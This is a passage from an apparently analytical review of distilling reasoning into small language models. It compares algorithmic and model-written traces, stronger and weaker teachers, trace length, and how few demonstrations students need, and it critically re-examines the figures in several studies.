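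The tiny graph shows where some of the difference comes from. Both programs choose at random between links in the same layer. The layer-by-layer program can take the two links from S in either order, then the four middle links in any order, then the two links to T in either order, which gives 2 × 24 × 2 = 96 equally likely traces. The depth-first program makes only three random choices, each between two links, so it has eight possible traces. Even a perfect student can't predict these choices, so its total surprisal would be ln 96, or about 4.6, for a layer-by-layer trace and ln 8, or about 2.1, for a depth-first trace, even though the depth-first trace can be longer.

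Some of the gap in confidence therefore comes from the traces, and would exist however well the students had learned. The comparison also changes both the search strategy and the amount of randomness. A layer-by-layer program that always took links in alphabetical order would be just as efficient and completely predictable. None of the five kinds of trace in the study does this, so the random order may have held back the layer-by-layer student, which might otherwise have done as well as the depth-first student.

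High average confidence doesn't guarantee success either. In the padded traces, the second copy of each step is certain and should raise the average, but accuracy didn't improve. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives a much starker example. In its task, several separate paths lead away from a start node, and the model has to write out the one that ends at a given goal. Only the first node after the start is hard to choose, because every later node follows from the one before it. The models learned to follow links but not to choose the right path. With *d* paths, they were right about one time in *d*, even after fitting 200,000 training examples perfectly.

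Suppose there are five paths of 20 nodes each. A student that gives each possible first node a probability of 0.2, and is certain about the other 19, has an average confidence of 0.96 but gets only 20% of the problems right. Average confidence over all tokens can be high even when the student is guessing the one token that decides the answer.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also found that even models trained from scratch solved the task when they had to write the same path in reverse, from the goal to the start. In that order, each node has only one possible predecessor, so the model doesn't need to plan.

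Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025), in *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, tested the effect of order more widely. In one of their tasks, each output is the previous output plus the next input, or 0 if that sum is negative. The inputs 3, −5 and 4 give the outputs 3, 0 and 4. A model that writes the outputs in this order does one small calculation for each, but in reverse order it has to work out the whole chain before writing the first one. On six tasks of this type, with 20 outputs each, models got at least 99.6% of sequences entirely right in the forward order and at most 9.4% in reverse.

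Sato and colleagues then chose an order by briefly training a small model on a mixture of orders and picking the one with the lowest early loss. On six harder tasks with several interacting variables, this method picked an order that worked well in five. In the sixth, the early losses were almost tied, and the method picked an order with a success rate of 1.4% when another reached 64.5%. Because the orders contain the same numbers, these results are better evidence for the value of predictability than a comparison of two search methods is. But they fit another explanation equally well. A good order leaves only a short calculation for each token, which could both lower the early loss and make the task learnable.

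A result that seems to contradict Alberghi and colleagues supports this explanation. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to visit every node of a tree. The models reliably learned to do this level by level but failed to do it depth-first. Before returning to a parent node in a depth-first search, a model must determine whether it has visited all the children, and the record of those visits was scattered across the trace. If a model retrieves each visit with 98% accuracy, it gets all of 32 visits right only 52% of the time. Once every step listed the children already visited, the models learned depth-first search as reliably as the level-by-level search. In the shortest-path traces, each step already repeats the whole path and its cost. Depth-first order may therefore help only when each step of the trace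 includes the information the model needs.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) report the hardest result for any explanation based on predictability. They trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces from A*, a standard search algorithm. One model was trained on the correct trace for each maze. Another was trained on the correct path for each maze but a trace from a different maze, so the steps had nothing to do with the problem. On new mazes like those in training, the model with correct traces found a valid path 80% of the time, the model with swapped traces 83%, and a model trained without traces 10%. On a second kind of maze, the figures were 56% with correct traces and 89% with swapped ones.

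A swapped trace should be harder to predict, because the maze in the question gives no clue to its next cell, but the model learned at least as well from swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent format matters more than correct content. Accuracy fell when they swapped only a small share of the traces, then recovered as the share approached 100%. For these mazes, the benefit can't have come from following the steps, though correct steps may still be useful in other tasks.

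On this evidence, average confidence is a useful sign that small models can learn from a demonstration, but it doesn't explain well why they can. It tends to be high when each step follows easily from the text just before it, which seems to help. But it can also be high for reasons unrelated to solving the problem.

### An algorithm and Claude as teachers

In the shortest-path study, programs wrote all the traces. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, compared a program with language models as teachers. Their task is to explain a security decision. An AI agent asks to do something, such as send an email, and a policy called GlassGate allows or blocks the request. The student sees the decision and the ten features of the request, but not the policy's rules. It has to name a minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that meets two conditions:

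- The values of these features guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features have.
- No feature can be left out without losing that guarantee.

The student can take up to 30 turns. In each turn, it can either query the policy's decision on an altered request or check whether a set of features is sufficient. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can work out every correct answer.

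A simple deletion algorithm always finds a minimal sufficient set of features, meaning a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed. It starts with all ten features and tries leaving out each in turn. If the remaining features are still sufficient, it drops that feature, and otherwise it keeps it. One pass of ten checks is enough because a feature that is necessary in a larger set is also necessary in any smaller set drawn from it.

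In one example, an agent tries to email data that includes login credentials to a public web domain. The request has other suspicious features, including personal data, a destructive purpose and two earlier violations. The algorithm first leaves out the tool (email). The other nine features are not enough to block the request, so it keeps the tool. It then leaves out the level of access. The rest are still enough, so it drops that feature. After ten checks, only the tool, the domain and the credentials remain, which are exactly the conditions of the rule that blocked the request.

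Arunkumar and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-4B on either 148 traces from the algorithm or 148 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They kept only Claude traces that ended in an exactly correct answer, so both sets had only correct answers and differed in how the teacher reached them. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0%. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested each student on 64 GlassGate requests and on 48 requests to three public policies it had never seen.

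| Seed | GlassGate, algorithm | GlassGate, Claude | Unseen policies, algorithm | Unseen policies, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 53% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 41% | 56% | 58% |
| 2 | 97% | 36% | 44% | 54% |
| Mean | 84% | 43% | 47% | 54% |

On GlassGate, the worst student of the algorithm beat the best student of Claude. With only three runs per teacher, complete separation would happen by chance one time in ten, but two of the three differences are far too large to come from the choice of test requests. The algorithm was clearly the better teacher for this task. This result is not an example of a capacity gap between language models, because the study did not include a weaker language model as a teacher.

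A student trained on 2,000 traces from the algorithm reached 92%. Arunkumar and colleagues credit the extra traces with a gain of 23 points, but they compare that score only with the 69% of seed 0, one of three students trained on 148 traces. The other two scored 88% and 97%, and only one student was trained on 2,000 traces, so the larger set may have helped by much less than 23 points, or not at all.

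As in the shortest-path study, models learned better from the more regular traces. A plausible explanation is that the algorithm's next check is fully determined once the policy has answered the previous one. Claude's next question, by contrast, depends on its judgment about which features look important, and a trace doesn't necessarily record why Claude chose that question. The study did not test this explanation separately. A version of the algorithm that tried the features in random order would be a useful comparison.

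### Learning the schedule without the method

The number and type of questions the students asked show what they had copied. On GlassGate, the students taught by the algorithm never probed the policy. They made about ten checks, one for each feature, and then answered. The Claude student in seed 0 learned to probe first and then check, as its teachers did, but it did not learn when to stop and averaged more than 25 checks where they had needed about seven.

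The deletion algorithm works on any policy, so a student that had learned it would do well on all of them. The student trained on 2,000 traces fell from 92% to 48% on the unseen policies. Its answers were still sufficient 94% of the time, but they often included features that didn't matter. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model with no training on the task, answered all 47 requests on the same policies correctly when told to remove unnecessary features, so the policies were not too hard for the method.

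One reason for the fall is that the students kept using a schedule of checks that suited ten features. On a policy with three features, where three checks are enough, they still made ten. On policies with seven and ten features, they made about fourteen. But the number of checks can't fully explain the fall, because one unseen policy also had ten features and the students of the algorithm solved at most 31% of its requests. Deletion also requires the student to update its current set after every reply. If it fails to drop a feature when it should, the final set is still sufficient but too large, which is the mistake the students usually made.

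Phua and colleagues found a related problem in transformers trained on search traces for logic puzzles. The right decision depended only on the current state of the puzzle, but the models also relied on earlier steps, so they could make different decisions in the same state if the steps before it differed. When Phua and colleagues blocked access to earlier steps, leaving the model only the puzzle and its current state, the inconsistency disappeared. A student of the deletion algorithm could fail similarly, by relying on its place in a familiar sequence instead of the last reply, but Arunkumar and colleagues did not test this directly.

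In the reverse experiment, a student trained on 80 algorithm traces from five public policies scored 92% on those policies but only 28% on GlassGate. This rules out GlassGate being just an unusually bad place to learn the method. In both directions, the student learned a version of the method that fitted the policies it had trained on.

On unseen policies the result reversed, and students trained on Claude's traces beat the algorithm's students in all three seeds, though only by five, one and five requests out of 48. On the unseen policy with ten features, the Claude students got nothing right, while the algorithm's students solved between 6% and 31%. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that the Claude students had a habit of naming few features, which happens to be correct when the true reason is short. The reversal is good evidence that the algorithm's large advantage did not carry over to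 unseen policies, but weak evidence that Claude's traces taught a more general method.

Training with an exact reward didn't solve the problem either. Arunkumar and colleagues gave the seed 0 Claude student further reinforcement learning, with the highest reward for exactly minimal answers. Its score on GlassGate rose from 53% to 56%, a difference of two requests. The student stopped probing and used all 30 turns for checks. In a second run, which started from another student, the score fell to 6%.

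The maze models of Valmeekam and colleagues also did poorly outside their training range. One model, trained on problems whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, solved 68% of new problems in that range but only 16% of problems that required 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. A program that runs A* doesn't become less accurate on longer problems. High accuracy on problems like those in training is therefore poor evidence that a student has learned an algorithm, even when its traces look right.

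### From one task to another

These experiments can isolate the effect of a trace's form, but that effect can differ between tasks. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Sudoku and on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. For each puzzle, they trained one model on complete depth-first searches, including the dead ends, and another only on the steps that led to the solution. At test time, the solution-only model could make several separate attempts, with a checker to pick out a correct one, so that both models used the same amount of computation.

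The solution-only model did better on CountDown, and the search-trained model did better on Sudoku. On CountDown, the search-trained model tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the program it had copied, while the solution-only model found different and usually faster routes to a solution. Qin and colleagues also trained a model on searches that left out one intermediate step, and it did about as well as the solution-only model. Training on searches with every step written out had apparently made the model less likely to compute steps internally, even when it could.

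The conclusion from either puzzle does not hold for the other. The shortest-path result might not hold beyond the one family of graphs it comes from, either. In those graphs, every partial path can reach the finish, so a depth-first search never hits a real dead end.

The size of the student may matter as well. A six-layer student trained on 32 million tokens of layer-by-layer traces did about as well as a three-layer student trained on 128 million. Alberghi and colleagues report this comparison only for layer-by-layer traces, so it doesn't show whether depth-first traces keep their advantage with larger students. Students also differ in their earlier training. A pretrained student already assigns higher probability to some styles of mathematical writing than to others, whereas a network that starts from random values hasn't learned any such preference.

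These tasks also never require the student to decide what kind of method a problem needs, which is a large part of ordinary reasoning. The shortest-path student always has to find a shortest path, and the GlassGate student always has to find a minimal reason. A student facing a new competition problem must choose a method before it can carry one out, and a trace that is excellent for teaching a fixed procedure may give it little help with that choice.

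## Direct comparisons of stronger and weaker teachers

When language models write the traces, researchers can compare two teachers by training copies of the same student on each one's demonstrations. The capacity gap first appeared in such comparisons between image classifiers. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) trained a small network, ResNet18, on the full probabilities of larger networks, using ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. ResNet18 misclassified 30.24% of test images without a teacher, and 30.57%, 30.79% and 30.95% with three teachers of increasing accuracy. All three teachers made the student worse, and the most accurate one produced the worst student. When Cho and Hariharan stopped the distillation partway and finished training on the correct labels alone, the error rates fell to 29.01%, 29.16% and 29.35%. All three students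 now did better than the one trained without a teacher, but the most accurate teacher still produced the worst of the three. Other groups reported similar gaps in 2020 and 2021.

### Equal numbers or equal cost

How teachers compare depends on how much each one is allowed to write. Most researchers give each teacher the same number of problems and attempts, but a weaker model usually needs less compute to run. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) instead compares teachers given equal compute. A model with *P* parameters needs about 2*P* arithmetic operations for each token it writes, so Google's Gemma2-9B can write three solutions with the compute Gemma2-27B needs for one.

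Extra attempts can more than make up for lower accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that the smaller model solves a problem 40% of the time and the larger one 55%, and that the smaller model gets three attempts to the larger model's one. The smaller model then has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of solving the problem at least once, compared with 55% for the larger model. It also produces 1.2 correct traces on average, compared with 0.55.

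On MATH, the 9B teacher solved 11% more of the training problems than the 27B teacher with the same compute, although more of its correct answers came with faulty reasoning. The student, Gemma-7B, scored about 6% higher in relative terms after training on the 9B teacher's traces than on the 27B teacher's. Gemma2-27B also improved more from the 9B model's traces than from its own. The weaker teacher's advantage was larger with Google's commercial models Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro. Flash cost a thirty-fifth as much per token, and Gemma-7B scored 32% higher in relative terms after training on 35 Flash attempts per problem than on one Pro attempt.

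These results don't reflect a capacity gap, because the stronger Gemma teacher produced better students when Bansal and colleagues took one attempt per problem from each model. The weaker teacher's advantage also depended on having an answer key. Without one, more than 65% of the solutions from both Gemma teachers were wrong, and students did slightly better with the stronger teacher, although Flash still beat Pro. In the two-level formulation of machine teaching, Bansal and colleagues fixed the budget for demonstrations, so a teacher that generates more of them within that budget can produce better students even if each demonstration is worth less.

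### Ten students and two kinds of comparison

Li and colleagues made two comparisons between teachers, using the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The first compared trace length in two 32B models from the Qwen family, QwQ-32B-Preview, which writes long traces, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which writes short ones. The second compared teacher size, using the 72B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. In each comparison, they kept only the problems that both teachers had solved and used the same number of demonstrations from each teacher. Ten instruction-tuned students trained for two passes on each set of demonstrations. Each student's overall score is an average over MATH, GSM8K, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, a set of 675 olympiad problems.

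The table gives the differences in percentage points. A negative number means the student did better with short traces or with the small teacher.

| Student | Long minus short, five tests | Long minus short, MATH only | Large minus small, five tests | Large minus small, MATH only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 | −8.4 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.7 | −4.8 | −1.9 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −10.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
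| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | −4.8 | +0.3 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | −2.1 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +0.5 | +6.6 | +7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.7 | +5.4 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +2.4 | +6.5 | +3.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.8 | +0.3 | +4.3 | +2.3 |

The result for trace length is convincing for small students. All five students with up to 3B parameters did better with short traces, and all five larger ones did better with long traces. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so the standard error of a difference between two scores is about one point, and the smallest students lost many times that with long traces. The larger students' gains depend more on a few hard questions. Qwen2.5-32B solved 12 of the 30 AIME problems after training on long traces and 3 after training on short ones. Those nine extra problems, together with nine more AMC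 questions, account for 10.5 points of its 13.7-point gain.

The evidence on teacher size is much weaker. Qwen2.5-0.5B has the largest loss in that column, 3.5 points, but five AMC questions account for 2.5 of those points, and the difference on MATH is no larger than its standard error. The results for the two 3B students are even less certain. One AIME question moves the five-test average by 0.67 points, and one AMC question moves it by 0.5. Llama-3.2-3B seems to gain 1.6 points from the large teacher, but without one AIME question and three AMC questions it would lose 0.6. Qwen2.5-3B shows little average difference (+0.3), but it scored 2.8 points lower on MATH, the most precise test, after training on the large teacher's traces.

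Li and colleagues repeated the comparison of teacher sizes with Llama teachers of 70B and 8B and Gemma teachers of 27B and 9B. Most of the differences were small, but their direction varied with student size. Across all three pairs of teachers, including the original pair, the 0.5B and 1B students did better with the smaller teacher in all six cases. The five students of 7B or more did better with the larger teacher in all fifteen cases, though once by only 0.02 points. The three students in between did better with the larger teacher in five cases and with the smaller one in four. These results are consistent with smaller teachers having a real but modest advantage for the very smallest students.

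A 7B student unsurprisingly does better with the 72B teacher than with the 3B teacher, which is a weaker model than the student. The 3B teacher is also the same model as one of the students, Qwen2.5-3B, so that student trained on its own solutions. The 14B, 32B and 70B students trained with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA can't explain why the better teacher changes between the 3B and 7B students, since no student up to 8B used it, but it makes the largest students' results harder to compare with the rest.

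### Eleven teachers and five students

When a comparison has only two teachers, it is hard to tell whether the result comes from their difference in strength or from another difference. Yang and colleagues compared eleven teachers. Each teacher wrote three sets of traces for the same 5,000 mathematics problems. They trained five base models on every set, for eight or ten passes. The students' scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, with four attempts at each question and three training runs for each teacher-student pair. The table lists the teachers by their own scores, with the average length of their traces.

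| Teacher | Own score | Tokens per trace | 14B Qwen-3 | 8B Llama-3.1 | 7B Qwen-2.5 | 4B Qwen-3 | 3B Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 10,900 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 12,600 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 12,100 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 2,600 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
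| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 13,100 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 9,100 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 3,800 | 69.5 | 17.9 | 42.7 | 48.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 10,500 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 34.2 |
| Nemotron-Super (49B) | 82.3 | 8,800 | 72.2 | 23.7 | 48.3 | 56.4 | 33.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 3,600 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 18.2 |
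| Magistral-Small (24B) | 71.0 | 11,000 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 30.6 |

A teacher's own score poorly predicts how well it teaches. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rank correlation between the teachers' scores and the student's scores in the table is about 0.05. Yang and colleagues report 0.13, which is the result if the DeepSeek-R1 student's score is 47.8, as they give it elsewhere in the paper, instead of 47.3. The highest correlation they report is 0.49, for Qwen-3-14B, and with only eleven teachers even that could easily be due to chance.

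The choice of teacher still matters a great deal. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 35.2 with Phi-4 as its teacher and 52.0 with Qwen-3-8B. Both teachers gave the right final answer in about 80% of their traces, so wrong answers in the demonstrations don't explain the difference.

Yang and colleagues note that GPT-OSS, a pair of open models from OpenAI, often produced poor students, and suggest that students find it harder to absorb reasoning from a distant model family. The table only partly supports this. DeepSeek-R1 is from a different family than every student, but it was almost the best teacher for Llama-3.1-8B. Nemotron-Super, which Nvidia built from a Llama model, was a worse teacher for that student than five others, four of them Qwen models. The two GPT-OSS models and Phi-4 were the three worst teachers for four of the five students, but they also wrote by far the shortest traces, so the table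 can't separate the effect of their family from the effect of short traces.

Comparisons within a model family avoid some of this problem. Four of the teachers are Qwen-3 models, and the largest, with 235B parameters, was the worst of the four for every student. It scored higher than the 4B model and wrote traces of about the same length, but its students scored 5.0 to 8.5 points lower than the 4B model's students. GPT-OSS-120B was also a worse teacher than GPT-OSS-20B for all five students, though it wrote shorter traces too. The Qwen-3 comparison is the clearest evidence in the grid that a stronger teacher can produce worse students. It does not show that small students are especially vulnerable, because the 14B student lost 5.0 points and the 3B student 6.9, while the largest loss, 8.5 points, was for a 4B student whose base model was also the starting point for the 4B teacher.

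Some of Yang and colleagues' other descriptions don't match their numbers. They give Qwen-3-4B-Thinking as an example of a weaker teacher that can be ineffective for a stronger student, Qwen-3-14B. That pair scored 76.8, 0.6 points below the best teacher for that student, and the 4B model itself scores higher than six other teachers. They also say that DeepSeek-R1 often fails to produce strong results with much weaker students, and cite Qwen-2.5-3B, which scored 4.6 points below its best result. But with DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.1-8B came within 0.1 points of its best result, even though it scored lower than Qwen-2.5-3B with every teacher. Yang and colleagues' more general conclusion, that neither size nor family gives a simple rule for choosing a teacher, fits the table much better. They then used the grid to test a score that predicts good pairings from token rank and surprisal.

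### Did the students improve at all?

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report the students' scores before distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated both comparisons with the six Qwen2.5 students, using Li and colleagues' public data and code, and added those scores. In most cases, the students were better at mathematics before they trained on any demonstrations than afterward.

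For a developer, this means that many of the differences in Li and colleagues' results show only which teacher did less damage. A mismatch between teacher and student could still explain the extra damage. But the best choice for most of these students was no distillation, and a ranking of harmful teachers is weak evidence about which one would help a student learn something it could not already do. The problem may be smaller in Yang and colleagues' grid, because their students were base models, but without a baseline we cannot tell whether Phi-4's students gained or lost.

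Kajitsuka and colleagues also object to keeping only the problems that both teachers solved. This filter suits comparing the quality of two traces for the same problem, but a developer would use every correct trace a teacher can supply. A stronger teacher supplies more of them, including traces for problems the weaker teacher can't solve. When Li and colleagues compared the 72B and 3B teachers, the filter kept 4,539 of the 7,500 problems. The removed problems included every one that only the 72B teacher could solve.

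### Tasks where the students had more to learn

For a fairer test, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose tasks where distillation was likely to help. They used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks such as sorting words, closing brackets and following a series of swaps, and kept the 15 tasks on which the teachers' average accuracy was more than 30 points above the students' before training. Most tasks had 150 training questions and 100 test questions. Each student was trained on all of its teacher's correct traces, and the students, from 0.5B to 7B, were all smaller than their teachers. One comparison used Qwen2.5-Instruct teachers of 14B and 72B, and the other used the same short-trace and long-trace 32B models as before.

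Distillation now helped in most cases. Kajitsuka and colleagues excluded tasks where any distilled student fell below its baseline, leaving 11 tasks for teacher size and 10 for trace length. They counted a capacity gap if the less capable teacher was better for the smallest students and its advantage shrank or reversed as the students got larger. They found a gap in 8 of the 11 tasks for teacher size but only 2 of the 10 for trace length. With two Gemma-2 teachers, they found a gap in one of five tasks.

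These counts treat small and large differences alike. In the eight tasks with a gap, the 0.5B student scored 2 to 26 points higher with the 14B teacher than with the 72B one, and in five of them the difference was 8 points or less. With 100 test questions, the standard error of such a difference can be as high as 7 points. In one of the eight tasks, classifying translation errors, the 14B teacher was itself slightly more accurate than the 72B one, so that task isn't an example of a weaker teacher doing better.

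Averages over all 15 tasks are less noisy. The next table gives these averages, calculated from Kajitsuka and colleagues' results for each task. The scores before distillation cover all the questions in each task, and the others cover only the test questions.

| Student | Before | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short-trace teacher | Long-trace teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
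| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

The smallest student did 4.4 points better with the smaller teacher, and the other three did about 2 points better with the larger one. The standard error of these differences is just under 2 points, before allowing for variation between training runs. This is close to the pattern Li and colleagues found for teacher size, and it now appears in students that gained a great deal from distillation. The difference between teachers is small compared with that gain, since the 0.5B student's score nearly doubled even with the less suitable teacher.

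The trace-length pattern disappeared on BIG-Bench Hard. The 0.5B student did 2.1 points better with the long-trace teacher, whereas on mathematics it had done 4.7 points worse. But the long traces were probably not very long, judging by the students' own responses. Students of the long-trace teacher wrote 339 to 449 tokens on average, and students of the short-trace teacher wrote 235 to 299. The long responses in Li and colleagues' mathematics example were several times longer. The BIG-Bench Hard results therefore give little information about whether small students can learn from traces of several thousand tokens.

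Kajitsuka and colleagues trained most of their students only once. They repeated the training with three random seeds on four tasks, and the standard deviation between seeds reached 12.7 points in one case. The repeated runs showed no consistent capacity gap, but neither had the original runs on those four tasks, so we can't use the repeats to judge whether the gaps in the other tasks were real. They also argue that noise makes their test more likely to miss a gap than to report a false one. But they claim that the gap does not consistently dominate, and a test that misses gaps is biased in favor of that conclusion.

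They advise checking first that distillation improves on the student's baseline and, if it does, choosing the stronger teacher when the teachers differ substantially in accuracy. The first step is sound for any task, but the support for the second comes mainly from two tasks, closing brackets and sorting words, where the stronger teachers did better.

### More traces or better traces

On the bracket task, the 72B teacher solved 90 of the 150 training questions and the 14B teacher solved 49. The 1.5B student scored 49% after training on the larger teacher's correct traces and 14% after training on the smaller teacher's. Kajitsuka and colleagues then applied the filter they had criticized, keeping only the 44 questions that both teachers had solved, and the student scored 12% with either teacher. Averaged over the four students, the difference between the two teachers on this task fell from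 18.5 points to 3.25.

The same thing happened on the bracket task in the comparison of trace lengths, except that the short-trace teacher was stronger there, solving 88 questions to the long-trace teacher's 61. The filter reduced the difference between their students from 15.5 points to 5.75. On word sorting, it reduced the difference from 5 points to 1.75 in one comparison and from 11.5 to 4.75 in the other. Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that the stronger teachers' advantage came mainly from supplying more data, and much less from better reasoning in each trace.

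That conclusion fits Bansal and colleagues' result, in which a weaker teacher produced better students by supplying more traces. In both studies, the teacher that provided more correct demonstrations usually had the better students, whether it was more accurate or made extra attempts that took little compute. On most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, however, the two teachers' totals differed by about 10% or less, and filtering made little difference to how the teachers compared.

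Filtering also removes the questions that only one teacher could solve, which are likely to be harder than average. A student trained on the 72B teacher's 90 bracket traces therefore saw more examples and probably harder ones. To separate the two effects, Kajitsuka and colleagues could have removed 46 of the 90 traces at random and compared the result with the filtered set. A developer choosing between the two teachers gets both benefits from the stronger one, but the distinction matters to a developer who could run more attempts with the weaker teacher, because extra attempts will add traces for questions it sometimes solves but none for questions it never solves.

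The filter removed the larger teacher's extra questions, so both teachers supplied traces for the same ones. The smallest student (0.5B) still scored 4.3 points higher on average with the smaller teacher (14B), almost the same lead as without the filter, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. The smaller teacher also led on average across all four students, by 65.7 to 64.3.

### Student size, trace length, style and forgetting

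A student's size may matter partly because small models know less. Li and colleagues compared two 1.5B-parameter students, a general model and a version that Alibaba had trained further on mathematics. The mathematics model lost less from long traces and gained more from the large teacher, so knowledge of the subject seems to reduce the gap even at the same size. Even a very small student can do well with the strongest teacher. On a multi-step arithmetic task that narrowly missed Kajitsuka and colleagues' selection, the 0.5B student scored 27% before training, 58% after training with the 14B teacher and 89% with the 72B teacher.

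The results on trace length conflict. Li and colleagues found that students up to 3B did better with short traces, while in Yang and colleagues' grid, teachers with longer traces tended to produce better students, including the 3B one. The rank correlation between trace length and student score was between 0.45 and 0.68. The two studies cover different ranges, since the shortest traces in the grid averaged about 2,600 tokens, several times the length of Li and colleagues' short ones. Yang and colleagues' students also trained for at least four times as many passes and could write up to about 32,000 tokens in the tests, twice Li and colleagues' limit. Small students may need more practice to learn the long style, and a higher limit gives them more chance to reach an answer. These experiments don't directly support either explanation. Yang and colleagues also used base models, which makes the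 conflict harder to explain because Li and colleagues found larger gaps in small base models than in instruction-tuned ones.

Style is even harder to isolate. Li and colleagues looked for the tokens whose rank changed most after training on long traces or on the large teacher's traces. Most were words that set the tone or direction of the text, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". This confirms that students pick up the teacher's style, but not that the style lowers their scores. In all of these comparisons, the teachers also differed in what they wrote, so a test of style would have to change the wording of the traces without changing the argument.

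Forgetting is a plausible reason for the losses on mathematics. An instruction-tuned model has already been carefully trained, and fine-tuning on a few thousand traces can undo some of that training. The damage can be severe even when the teachers are good at the task. On a simple counting task used by Kajitsuka and colleagues, all four teachers had an accuracy of about 90% or higher. The 7B student scored 82% before distillation and between 40% and 56% afterwards, depending on the teacher.

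In a further test on mathematics, Kajitsuka and colleagues used batches ten times as large. The 7B student saw the same demonstrations but made a tenth as many parameter updates, and it lost less of its original ability. Li and colleagues had proposed mixing traces from two teachers as a remedy, but they had used the larger batches only for the mixed data. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used the larger batches for the large teacher's traces alone, the student did at least as well as with the mixed data.

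Fewer updates leave the student closer to its starting point, which is consistent with forgetting as the cause, but they would also limit the harm from an unsuitable style or poor traces. Kajitsuka and colleagues leave the cause open. The test shows that a teacher can look unsuitable to a developer because of the training settings. Cho and Hariharan found the same problem in image classification in 2019, when three teachers that seemed harmful became useful once distillation stopped earlier.

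## Experiments that vary the number and content of demonstrations

Two teachers' demonstrations usually differ in many ways at once, so some researchers have kept the student fixed and changed the demonstrations directly, either by using far fewer of them or by deliberately damaging them. Some students improve greatly after training on a few hundred demonstrations, and some improve almost as much from demonstrations with wrong answers as from correct ones. Both results raise the question of how much students learn from the demonstrations and how much they could already do.

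### Hundreds of demonstrations or a million

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 800 demonstrations, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5% to 63.3%. To find difficult problems, they started with tens of millions and removed those that a 7B mathematics model solved within four attempts. A stronger 32B model then tried each remaining problem 32 times, and they kept the 2,125 that it solved only one to three times. Three reasoning models wrote the solutions, which Ye and colleagues ranked with a simple formula that gives higher scores for length, checking words such as "verify", hesitation words such as "perhaps", and connectives such as "therefore".

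The developers of s1, another 32B model, chose 1,000 problems from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, diversity and quality. Training on the whole pool helped little more, but choosing 1,000 problems at random, for diversity alone or for trace length alone led to scores around 30% lower on AIME 2024. s1 also became known for scoring higher when its developers made it write for longer. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that this effect appears in models with or without distillation, and that most of it comes from lower scores when responses are cut short. The effect is therefore not evidence of what the 1,000 examples taught.

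DeepSeek trained its distilled models on about a thousand times as much data. Around 600,000 of its 800,000 samples were reasoning traces selected for correct answers and readable text, and the rest covered other tasks such as writing. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) used 1.2 million demonstrations, after more than 1,000 smaller experiments on what to select for. Models did better when the questions came from the one or two best sources instead of many, when a language model had rated the questions as difficult or answered them at length, and when the data included many answers to each question. None of the methods tested for filtering out bad answers made a significant difference.

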